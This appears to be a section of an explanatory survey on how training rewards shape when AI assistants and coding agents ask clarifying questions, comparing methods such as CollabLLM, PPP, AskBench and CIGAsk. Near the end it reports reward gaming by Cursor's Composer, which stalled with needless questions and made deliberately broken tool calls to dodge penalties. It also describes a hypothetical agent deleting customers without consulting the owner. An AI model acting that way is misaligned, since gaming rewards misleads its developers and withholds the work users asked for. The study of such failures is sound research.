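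A model that asks more questions may still misunderstand its user. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also describes most of the feedback on the model as negative. He gives an overall impression and doesn't count the model's questions, but his complaint is a reason not to assume that the change OpenAI describes in GPT-6 Astra has solved the problem in GPT-6.2 Astra.

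## Chat assistants trained on single replies and on whole conversations

The models inside these agents also work as chat assistants, and their training for that role could discourage questions whatever the coding tasks contain. In preference training, people or language models compare several replies to the same message, and developers train the assistant to write replies like the preferred ones. Developers often first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores new replies in place of the raters.

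Raters usually see the conversation so far and the candidate replies, but not what would happen next. A direct answer is useful right away if the model assumed what the rater meant, but a clarifying question helps only in later turns. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why assistants tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request.

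If raters score a chat assistant's clarifying question without seeing what follows, the reward for asking depends only on what they think of the question itself, no matter how vague the user's request was. This is similar to a harness where asking a question ends the attempt.

### Questions in preference data

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for this effect during training. They used conversations between people seeking emotional support and human helpers. A model read each conversation up to one of the helper's turns and then wrote that turn. The researchers tested ten copies of Mistral 7B saved during supervised fine-tuning and ten saved during preference training. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on whether the model asked questions where the helper had. During preference training, the model's agreement with the helper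 on when to ask steadily worsened, for both follow-up and clarifying questions.

The experiment measured how often the model asked questions as well as agreement. Follow-up questions made up 20.0% of the model's turns after fine-tuning and 16.0% after preference training, compared with 27.9% of the helpers' turns. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9% of the model's turns, a difference within the margin of error, while the helpers' rate was about 3%. The experiment suggests that preference training reduced follow-up questions, but it provides little evidence about how often the model asked clarifying ones.

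The researchers also searched UltraFeedback, the synthetic preference data they had used, and found questions in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of rejected ones. Short-sighted rating would produce this pattern, but so would a dataset of mostly clear requests, for which a direct answer is better. Counting questions only in replies to vague requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

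### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues give the example "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. Both answered without clarifying which sport the user meant. Suppose one rater means soccer, another means American football, and the model can give the correct answer for either sport.

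| Reply | Judged on its own | Judged after the next exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Names the soccer player | Satisfies one rater | Satisfies one rater |
| Names the American football player | Satisfies one rater | Satisfies one rater |
| Asks which sport | Satisfies neither | Satisfies both |

In their method, each rater answers the model's clarifying question, reads its next reply, and only then decides whether that reply gave the expected answer. The reply that satisfies the most raters wins, and a direct answer wins any tie. If both raters had meant soccer, naming the soccer player would therefore have beaten asking the question.

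Apart from this tie rule, asking a question carries no penalty, so a question is preferred if it satisfies even one more rater than the best direct answer. The raters were also simulated, one for each distinct correct answer that people had recorded in existing datasets, so a reading that one person in a hundred intended could count as much as the obvious one. An assistant trained this way might ask 99 people a needless question in order to help one other person.

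Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, about 60% of them ambiguous. In their main comparison, the models always asked before answering, and preference training affected only which question they asked. The models' answers scored 33 to 37 out of 100 on F1, which balances precision and recall, when the preferences depended on the next answer. The scores were 28 to 31 when the preferences came from a standard reward model trained on single replies.

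This supports the claim that single-reply ratings are poor at picking out useful questions. It doesn't show that such ratings stop a model from asking, because models in both conditions asked every time. Besides looking ahead, the new method had the advantage of checking answers against the correct ones, which the standard reward model never saw.

In another experiment, the models could choose whether to ask. Training on the new preferences raised the share of questions on which Llama 2 asked for clarification from 12% to 56%. For the other two models, the share rose from roughly 40% to 60%. Answer scores rose by one to four points.

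The models were barely better than chance at deciding when to ask, as measured against human judgments of ambiguity. Llama 2's decisions matched those judgments 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked just as often but at random. These figures imply that it asked about roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the clear ones. It did somewhat better on a measure that also depends on whether its direct answer would have been right, where it scored 61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random asking.

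Asking questions improved the answers even when the request was clear, partly because the simulated user could see the correct answer and gave hints that a real user wouldn't have known to give. Given the query "Who won the nobel prize for peace in 2014?", one model asked which individual or organization had won it. The simulated user replied that it meant "the individuals who won", and the model then named both winners. A model trained to answer directly had named only one.

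### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each reply that the assistant might give, GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for up to two more turns. The researchers ran this simulation three times and averaged the reward, which for each conversation was

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

Task success compares the final document, program or answer with a reference. The middle term is a penalty for the tokens that the user has to read and write. For coding and mathematics, λ was 0.0005, so an extra 200 tokens lowered the reward by 0.1, and the penalty stopped growing at 2,000 tokens. Interactivity is a language model's rating from 0 to 1. Under the published judging instructions, an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets top marks, so the reward may have encouraged questions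 for their own sake.

Wu and colleagues made three test tasks by giving the simulated user a complete goal and telling it to be vague at first. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions.

| Task | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to one of 100 target articles (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
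| Coding: average pass rate on 600 problems | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers to 200 problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is an average of relative gains over the prompted model. In absolute terms, CollabLLM gained about two points on writing and coding, and four on mathematics, which amounted to eight more correct answers. It also wrote less, averaging 2,370 tokens per mathematics conversation compared with the original model's 3,400.

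In one coding example, which reply scores higher depends on the reward. The user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes the code at once and adds unrequested steps, such as removing common words. CollabLLM first asks about details such as which tool to use and how to handle errors. A judge rating the helpfulness of each reply alone preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. When the reward included two further turns, the question scored much higher because it led to a program that passed every test.

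Wu and colleagues also trained versions on the writing task with different rewards. Rewards based on simulated future turns produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than rewards for the immediate reply. One of the immediate rewards also combined task success, length and interactivity, so simulating future turns seems to have contributed more than the judge's preference for questions did.

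The version of CollabLLM trained on coding was tested for needless questions on Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. If one request in ten were ambiguous, then for every hundred requests, training would add about four clarifying questions on ambiguous requests and sixteen on clear ones. GPT-4o asked about only 4.4% of the clear questions, but it also failed to ask about most of the ambiguous ones.

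Later tests also score the whole conversation. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) awards points for identifying what the user meant and subtracts points for the amount of text the assistant writes and for useless questions. It found that models with similar accuracy could differ substantially in efficiency. Because the test contains only ambiguous requests, it can show whether a model asks too many questions about a vague request, but not whether it asks needless questions about a clear one.

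### Real people in place of simulated users

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Those who used CollabLLM rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 56.9% gave 9 or more, compared with 39.3% for the original model. Their satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model. They spent 10.4% less time than people using the original model and 15.6% less than people using the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. CollabLLM had this fault too, as one participant complained of having to repeat information.

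Training with a simulated user can also give an assistant habits that don't help real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small assistant with rewards for whole conversations, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, as in CollabLLM, and the other was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic, fine-tuned simulator beat it 58% of the time.

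So a reward that covers the whole conversation isn't enough if the simulated person's replies are too cooperative or too tidy. This doesn't overturn CollabLLM's user study, which used a different model, reward and task. Suh and colleagues also measured which assistant people preferred overall, and clarifying questions were only one possible influence on that preference.

People's ratings of whole conversations can mislead too. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing a recommendation. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

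If developers asked people to rate whole conversations, assistants might therefore earn credit for questions that made users feel understood but didn't improve the result. These raters could overvalue questions, whereas raters who see only one reply may undervalue them. Checking the finished work against what the user needed, as CollabLLM's task-success term does, partly guards against this.

### Short-sighted ratings or complete tasks

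If assistants learn not to ask because raters look only one reply ahead, this should happen even when their training is full of vague requests. If the cause is training on complete tasks, it should happen even when the reward covers everything that follows the question. Coding agents are usually rewarded in this second way, since the tests run on the finished program after many steps. If they ask fewer questions as that training goes on, short-sighted raters can't be the reason, though the model may have lost some of the habit in earlier preference training.

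Researchers could tell the explanations apart by training four copies of the same model and counting how many questions each copy asks on vague and clear requests before and after training.

| What the reward covers | Training includes vague requests | All training requests are complete |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | Fewer questions if short-sighted rating is a cause | Fewer questions if either is a cause |
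| The whole conversation | Questions survive | Fewer questions if complete tasks are a cause |

CollabLLM's writing experiment used vague requests. Its results favour training on whole conversations over training on single replies, although it measured interactivity and not the number of clarifying questions. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on complete requests, so their experiments can't rule out an effect from training on complete tasks.

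Counting how often an ordinary model asks questions after each stage of its training would also help identify the cause. A drop during preference training would suggest that the ratings are responsible, while a drop during later reinforcement learning on coding or mathematics would suggest that the tasks are. In the closest existing data, from Tülu 3, abstention rose during preference training. That is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards answering, but abstention includes many responses that aren't questions.

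Changing the training examples can teach a model when to ask, without a reward based on later turns. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found that supervised fine-tuning rapidly improved models' decisions about whether to ask or answer, but their final answers remained much less accurate, even when they had made the right decision.

Beam was trained both with simulated users and on single replies. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's preference training cut each conversation off after the user's first message and compared the model's reply with a fixed one. If judging single replies strongly suppressed questions, preference training should have removed the needless questions Beam had learned from training with simulated users.

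Reflection had to add penalties for unnecessary follow-up questions and for "clarifying instead of answering". This suggests that the tasks affected Beam's questions more than the single-reply comparisons did, although the balance between the two kinds of training could also explain why the penalties were needed. With the penalties, Beam asked fewer questions, but Reflection doesn't report whether it still asked when the first message was vague.

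## Rewards that teach agents which questions to ask

Reflection added its penalties after Beam had started asking needless questions. Other research groups have designed rewards around questions from the start, so they had to decide what makes a question worth a user's time. They also trained comparison models that were rewarded only for completing the task. These comparisons are directly relevant to the argument about fully specified tasks because they show how ordinary task rewards affect a model's tendency to ask questions when some tasks are missing details and someone is available to answer.

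### Rewarding only the finished task

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Seed-OSS-36B with PPP, a method that rewards an agent for completing the task, sparing the user effort and respecting the user's preferences. The tasks were answering hard search queries and finding the functions in a program that must change to fix a bug. A language model first cut the bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11, and a simulated user had the full versions. The researchers also trained copies of the model without some of the three rewards.

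The copy rewarded only for task success found the right functions about as well as the one trained with all three parts of PPP (F1 scores of 56.8 and 56.3 out of 100). But only 42% of its sessions were easy on the user, compared with 76% for full PPP and 44% for the untrained model. In a related comparison, the untrained model asked about 0.5 questions per session. An agent trained with no bonus or penalty for its questions asked 4.65, and 51% of them were good. With the bonus and penalties, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good.

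So training without a price on questions didn't silence this agent. It made the agent ask far more often and waste about half its questions. The tasks explain much of this. Twelve of every 13 training prompts were vague, somebody always replied, and a question cost nothing, so under the decision rule any question with a chance of helping was worth asking. (One of the simulated users also wanted at least three questions, which may have raised the count if the preference reward was active in that comparison.)

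*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Qwen2.5-7B was trained to answer questions about financial tables, and GPT-4o played a user who could clarify the 16% of questions that were ambiguous. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the trained model asked for clarification on 9% of the ambiguous questions and 3.5% of the clear ones.

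Two of the mechanisms from the first section could explain this. Most of the questions given to the model were clear, so asking for clarification seldom changed the outcome. After supervised fine-tuning, the model never asked for clarification in tests, even though its training examples included clarifying questions, so reinforcement learning had few to reward. The training settings also list a deduction of 0.3 for a badly worded clarifying question, which may have discouraged early attempts.

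In the two experiments, the agent given mostly vague tasks asked too many questions, while the one given mostly clear tasks asked hardly any. These results suggest that rewarding only results doesn't always suppress questions. But the experiments also used different models and tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of the share of vague requests.

### Charging for the user's effort

In PPP, the reward for a run is

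R = task success + effort + preferences.

The simulated user rates each question by the effort needed to answer it. A question is easy if the full request contains the answer. It is medium if the answer isn't there and the user has to think before replying "I don't know". It is hard if the user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting the code. A run earns a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are easy. Otherwise, it loses 0.1 for each medium question and 0.5 for each hard one.

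The preference term adds another 0.05 if the agent follows the user's preference and subtracts points if it doesn't. Some simulated users answer only multiple-choice questions, and some answer only at the start. One wants no questions at all, so the agent loses a full point for asking anything, as much as it earns for solving the task.

The published formula then limits a run's total to between 0 and 1, so the bonuses add nothing to a perfect run, and an agent that fails the task completely isn't penalized for asking several hard questions.

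Training raised the average score across both jobs and all three qualities from 45.3 to 62.0. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points is over PPP's starting model, although Sun and colleagues describe it as a gain over strong models including GPT-5, which averaged 40.4. Four of the six scores in the average measure user effort and preferences, which the reward targeted directly. The two task scores rose by 17.7 and 8.4 points.

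After training, the agent asked a question on every vague bug report, up from half, and Sun and colleagues report that it still seldom asked on complete ones. Making one in 13 training prompts complete therefore seems to have been enough to teach it the difference. But an agent can tell an 11-word report from a 194-word one by length alone, without judging what is missing. A better test would be a 190-word report that omits one decisive fact.

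*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded an agent for asking questions without penalizing unnecessary ones. Qwen2.5-7B received one score for marking its reasoning and its question correctly and another for the quality of the question, as rated by a language model. With a simulated customer, success at tasks such as booking a hotel rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and conversations became shorter. The training conversations were built around ambiguous requests, and the researchers didn't count needless questions on clear ones. They warn that without a penalty for unnecessary questions, an agent could learn to ask long or repetitive ones to collect the reward.

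### Which facts matter and which the user knows

PPP gives the same effort bonus for every easy question, so asking for the software version counts as much as asking for the error message, even if only the error message would help the agent find the fault. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which facts make a difference and then built a reward from the results.

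They hid one to three kinds of information from bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and had a coding agent attempt 700 of the shortened reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7%. To divide the loss among the kinds of information, they used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over the combinations in which it can appear. Information about the error scored 0.183, details of how to write the fix 0.098, and the behaviour the user expected 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is only a rough guide.

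They then counted a question as one a user could answer if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Requests for an error trace or the Python version tended to meet this test, while questions about the internal order in which parts of a program run tended to fail it. The full report is an imperfect stand-in for a person, who may know things they never wrote down or may have forgotten things they wrote.

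The resulting reward is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1, for a set of questions. The scores measure whether the questions avoid facts already stated, whether they are specific to this report and different from one another, whether the user can answer them, and whether they ask about the kinds of fact that matter most. A set that fails an early check scores zero on the later ones. Otherwise a model could, for example, score well on answerability by asking for facts it already had.

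The researchers didn't base the reward on whether the coding agent solved the task, because that would have required running the agent for up to 30 steps on every set of questions. The reward also has no explicit penalty for each question, but each score is an average over the questions, so adding a weak one can lower the reward. For example, if the other questions are all answerable and distinct, adding one about a less important kind of fact only lowers the importance score. This gives the model some reason to keep its list short.

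Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, which asks all its questions before a separate agent starts coding. They tested it on 250 shortened reports.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
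| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions; its lead of 1.2 points amounts to three tasks. The paper reports that CLARITI reached 88% of the performance achieved with full reports, but this figure includes tasks that the agent could solve without any answers. CLARITI's questions recovered 75% of the performance lost to the missing information.

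Only 37% of each model's questions had an answer, so CLARITI got about 1.1 answers per task and GPT-5 about 1.9. CLARITI did as well with fewer answers, which suggests that it asked about more useful facts. It asked about the error in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. In one case, the shortened report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for a screenshot, while GPT-5 asked, among other things, how the spaces were represented in an intermediate file, which few people reporting such a bug would know.

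Without the score for importance, training produced a model that helped solve only 32.0% of tasks. Without the score for answerability, the figure was 24.4%, little better than asking no questions. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions, but this is doubtful. The share of answerable questions in that run fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 Nano did five points better with the same share. Something else about those questions probably made them less useful.

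Neither the training nor the test included complete reports, so the results don't show whether CLARITI would still ask their authors questions. It did ask nothing about one shortened report on which all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, so it doesn't always ask.

### Paying for the question or for the reply

A reward can score an agent's question before anyone answers it, by checking whether the agent asked for a detail on a prepared list of what is missing. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) used this approach in *When and What to Ask*, with the AskBench benchmark. A language model removes details from an exam question and lists them. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The list includes his age, his medical history, the sudden onset and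 the ECG details.

A second language model reads each message from the agent and assigns the reward.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some points on the list | 0.8 |
| Asks about every point on the list | 1.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
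| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Like HiL-Bench's reward, AskBench's matches questions to a list of gaps, but it penalises answering early much more heavily than asking a useless question. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on incomplete questions in mathematics and medicine. The model obtained every missing point before answering in 68% of test cases, up from 21%, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. Asking better questions explains only part of the gain in accuracy, because the model also improved on complete questions, rising from 31% to 50% on a set of graduate-level science questions, for instance.

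Li and colleagues reward the reply instead. In their method, CIGAsk, a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and without it. The gain from a question is

G = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

The method limits G to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. A separate term adds 0.3 if the agent asked about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 if it failed to ask about an ambiguous request or asked about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus. The reward also includes the quality of the final answer, scored from 0 to 1. The estimates have to come from a frozen copy of the model, because a model that scores its own questions changes the scale as it learns. When the researchers let the model score its own questions, it asked about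 only 23% of ambiguous requests.

They designed the reward after finding that prompting alone failed. Qwen2.5-7B asked about every query when a prompt told it to ask first. When another prompt let it choose, it asked about 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of the clear ones, which is slightly worse than choosing at random. Its questions could also be too vague to help. Larger models may respond better to instructions, as Codex did on HiL-Bench.

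The two rewards can be compared on one of their examples. A user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, for which the answer is 73,260. The prompted model asked for more context, learned only that the user was asking about the operating loss carryforward, and answered 131,028. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and answered correctly.

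Suppose the year is the only point on AskBench's list, and an agent that asks a question gives its answer on the last turn. For CIGAsk, suppose the reply "2019" raises the frozen model's probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.9. G is then log(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, which adds 0.24. The table also includes two agents that answer immediately.

| What the agent does | AskBench | CIGAsk |
|---|---|---|
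| Asks which period, answers correctly | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | 0.24 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.54 |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | −0.8 − 1.0 = −1.8 | 0 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |
| Answers at once, correctly by luck | −2.0 | −0.3 + 1.0 = 0.7 |
| Answers at once, wrongly | −2.0 | −0.3 + 0 = −0.3 |

Both rewards rank the precise question first, but AskBench deducts 0.8 for the vague one, while CIGAsk adds 0.3 because the request was ambiguous and the agent asked something. The useless reply to the vague question adds nothing more. CIGAsk also gives a correct guess most of the credit, while AskBench scores it as low as a wrong one, which removes any incentive to guess.

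A point on the list may also be irrelevant to the diagnosis. If the ECG is already conclusive, AskBench still gives 0.8 for a question about the patient's age. The reply would hardly change the frozen model's estimate, however, so G would be close to zero. In this respect CIGAsk is closer than AskBench to the value of information.

CIGAsk and AskBench's published formula differ most in how they score complete requests. If the user had asked for the 2019 figure, an immediate correct answer would have earned 1.0 from CIGAsk. The AskBench formula would still have deducted 2.0 for that answer, but would have given 0.2 for a pointless question followed by a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues never applied the formula to complete requests, but a model trained with it has no chance to learn that answering at once can be right.

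CIGAsk's protection against needless questions is also incomplete. Asking about a clear request costs 0.3, but the reply earns that back if G exceeds 1, meaning that it makes the correct answer at least 2.7 times as likely. This could happen if the model has misread a clear request and the user restates it. In the ablation without the gain term, the model asked about 17% of clear requests, compared with 26% for the full method. (The method rescales the two parts of the reward separately during training, so this threshold is approximate.)

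### Asking often and judging when to ask

A high rate of asking on vague requests doesn't show that an agent knows when to ask, because an agent that always asks would score 100%. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately reports judgment accuracy, the share of all requests that the agent handles correctly, by asking about vague ones and going ahead with complete ones. Its tests use IN3, a collection of both kinds of request.

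Zhao and colleagues also tested their model on IN3, where training on incomplete questions raised its rate of asking on vague tasks by 29 percentage points but its judgment accuracy by only 8. Their percentages fit a sample of 17 vague tasks and 8 complete ones. If that was the sample, the untrained model asked questions on 11 of the vague tasks and none of the complete ones, so it judged 19 of 25 correctly, or 76%. After training, it asked on 16 of the vague tasks but also on 3 of the complete ones, so it judged 21 of 25 correctly, or 84%.

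Even that improvement depends on most of the tasks being vague. If half had been complete, the same rates would have produced a drop from 82% before training to 78% after it. Zhao and colleagues describe the extra questions as a cautious bias that developers can adjust, and treat them as a secondary matter of efficiency. With only eight complete tasks, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect from their reward.

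CLEAT's own reward compares what happens when the agent asks a question with what happens when it doesn't. The method usually runs five continuations from the same point in a conversation. In two, the agent proceeds as it sees fit, and in the other three it first receives the answer to a chosen question. The question's value is the difference in average results between the two groups. If the agent succeeds half the time without the answer and every time with it, the question is worth 0.5. This value is an experimental measurement of the 1 − p from the first section.

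The comparison can identify questions that are informative but useless. If an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline, asking which airline the user prefers tells it something about the user but can't affect the choice, while asking when the user has to arrive can. In one variant, the researchers used a measure of information instead of this value to decide which questions to try during training. Scores improved in four of six tests but fell below those of a version with no guidance in the other two.

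With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT reached 84% judgment accuracy on IN3. The best competing method, supervised fine-tuning, reached 77%, and the untrained model 66%. But CLEAT applies a penalty for each question only if the test sets one. Otherwise its controller, the part that decides when to intervene, triggers a question whenever it predicts any gain.

Judgment accuracy also has a weakness, because it treats a needless question and a missed one as equally bad. The full CIGAsk model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Since only 16% of the requests were ambiguous, about six in ten of the requests it asked about were clear. Its judgment accuracy was therefore about 76%, while a model that never asked would have scored 84%. Yet its answers scored 0.80, compared with 0.58 for the fine-tuned version that never asked. Whether that gain justifies the extra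 questions depends on how much the user's time matters.

The starting model also matters. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, it asked clarifying questions about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, which implies a judgment accuracy of about 94%. So the reward alone doesn't cause the over-asking seen with Qwen. The methods differ in how well their training and tests could reveal over-asking.

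| Method | Complete requests in training | Test for needless questions | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP (Sun and colleagues) | 1 in 13 | How often it asked on complete requests | Simulated users, then 33 people |
| CLARITI (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | None | Only on incomplete requests | Simulated user |
| AskBench (Zhao and colleagues) | None | Questions after the list was covered, and asking on a few complete tasks | Simulated user |
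| CIGAsk (Li and colleagues) | 84% in the main dataset | How often it asked on clear requests | Simulated user |
| CLEAT (Huang and colleagues) | Probably some, since IN3 contains both kinds | Judgment accuracy on both kinds | Simulated user |

PPP's mixture has few complete requests and many vague ones. This is nearly the reverse of the mixture that worked for the larger models in the mathematics experiments, where one problem in ten was unanswerable. None of these groups varied the mixture while keeping the reward fixed, so the best mixture for teaching agents to ask questions remains unknown.

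### Users who never tire

Most of these methods train with simulated users, who answer the tenth question as readily as the first. CLARITI's training needed no replies, because a language model scored its questions against the shortened and full reports. CollabLLM penalized the amount of text a user had to read and write, but PPP's reward has no such running penalty. Under PPP, an agent could ask 20 easy questions, more than a person would probably answer, and still receive the full effort bonus unless the simulated user had asked for fewer.

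Simulated users also tend to reply exactly as the method requires. CIGAsk instructs GPT-4o to answer only the point the agent asked about, in under 20 words, and to challenge vague questions. A real user might misunderstand the question, answer a different one or not know what they want.

Li and colleagues tested how much the simulated user's quality matters by replacing GPT-4o in that role with weaker models during training. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the user, the agent still asked about 86% of ambiguous requests. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it asked about only 46%, and the agent's answers got worse. In a check of eight cases, the smaller model's reply matched the user's intention only once. For example, when the agent asked which expense the user meant, the model named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs.

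The agent sensibly learned to ask less when answers were unreliable. So an agent trained with an unusually reliable user may overestimate how useful a real person's answers will be and ask too many questions.

CLEAT would be especially hard to train with people. It needs to return to the same point in a conversation several times, with the same user wanting the same thing, and a person would remember the earlier attempts. AskBench's problem is that one language model both plays the user and scores the agent. When Zhao and colleagues had other models re-score 50 conversations, they nearly always agreed on whether the final answer was correct, but they agreed only 60–80% of the time on how to score earlier turns, where the agent asks its questions.

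Of the five methods in the table, only PPP was tested with real people. Thirty-three participants with programming experience worked with PPP, its untrained starting model or GPT-5, in a planned total of 300 sessions. PPP asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79%. They gave PPP an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. Participants could see the full bug report and the correct repair, so they were much better prepared to answer questions than most users would be.

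Even so, some users complained that the agent asked too many questions or generic ones, or that it kept repeating itself when they couldn't supply a detail. PPP also asked more questions that people found hard to answer than the other two models did, although its reward penalised hard questions five times as heavily as medium ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between which questions were hard for the simulated user and which were hard for real people.

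The PPP agent resolved the problem in 71% of its sessions, compared with 70% for the untrained model and 85% for GPT-5. Its questions made people more satisfied but didn't noticeably increase the share of problems it solved. This may be because it was trained to find the faulty functions but not to repair them.

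## Cursor's Composer, an agent that learned to ask too much

Most of the agents that asked too many questions in the experiments above had trained with simulated users. Cursor ran into the same problem with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained its coding model, Composer, on responses from programmers who were already using the product.

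Composer mainly trains in simulated coding environments, on tasks such as rebuilding a deleted feature until the tests pass. Jackson and colleagues say it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Training on real users also avoids the errors a simulated user introduces.

Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases it again. The cycle takes about five hours, so the responses come from almost the same model that is being trained. With older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

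Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. A bad edit could lower its score, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates "decrease precipitously" if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

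Composer had previously learned a similar way to avoid being penalized for failure. Cursor used to discard any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, and Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Counting questions as failures would have discouraged the useful ones too.

### Why asking scored better than editing

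Cursor hasn't published its formula, but an invented one shows how the fault can arise. Suppose a grader scores each response separately, giving +1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user rejects and 0 for a question. If the user would keep the edit with probability p, editing earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is below zero whenever p is less than 0.5, so the agent does better to ask whenever it expects to fail more often than succeed. If p is 0.4, editing earns −0.2, while asking any question, even one unrelated to the task, earns 0.

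One remedy is to deduct a penalty c for each question. The agent then asks only when p is below (1 − c)/2, which is 0.45 if c is 0.1. Another is to credit a question only for what happens later. The whole conversation then gets +1 if it ends with an edit the user keeps and −1 if it doesn't, minus the penalty for any questions. The table compares the three rewards when p is 0.4 and the answer to a useful question would raise it to 0.9.

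| Reward | Edit at once | Ask a useless question | Ask a useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response separately | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each response separately, questions cost 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Whole conversation, questions cost 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The penalty for asking, on its own, makes the agent ask less often but can't teach it which questions are worth asking. Only the third reward can, because under it a question increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of success by more than c/2.

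The first reward leads an agent to ask needless questions on hard requests, but it can also make the agent ask too little when it is moderately uncertain. In the mailing-list example, the agent has a 70% chance of guessing correctly, so acting earns 0.4 on average and asking earns 0. The agent would therefore delete the customers without consulting the owner. Under the third reward, asking would earn 0.9 if the owner's answer settled the matter.

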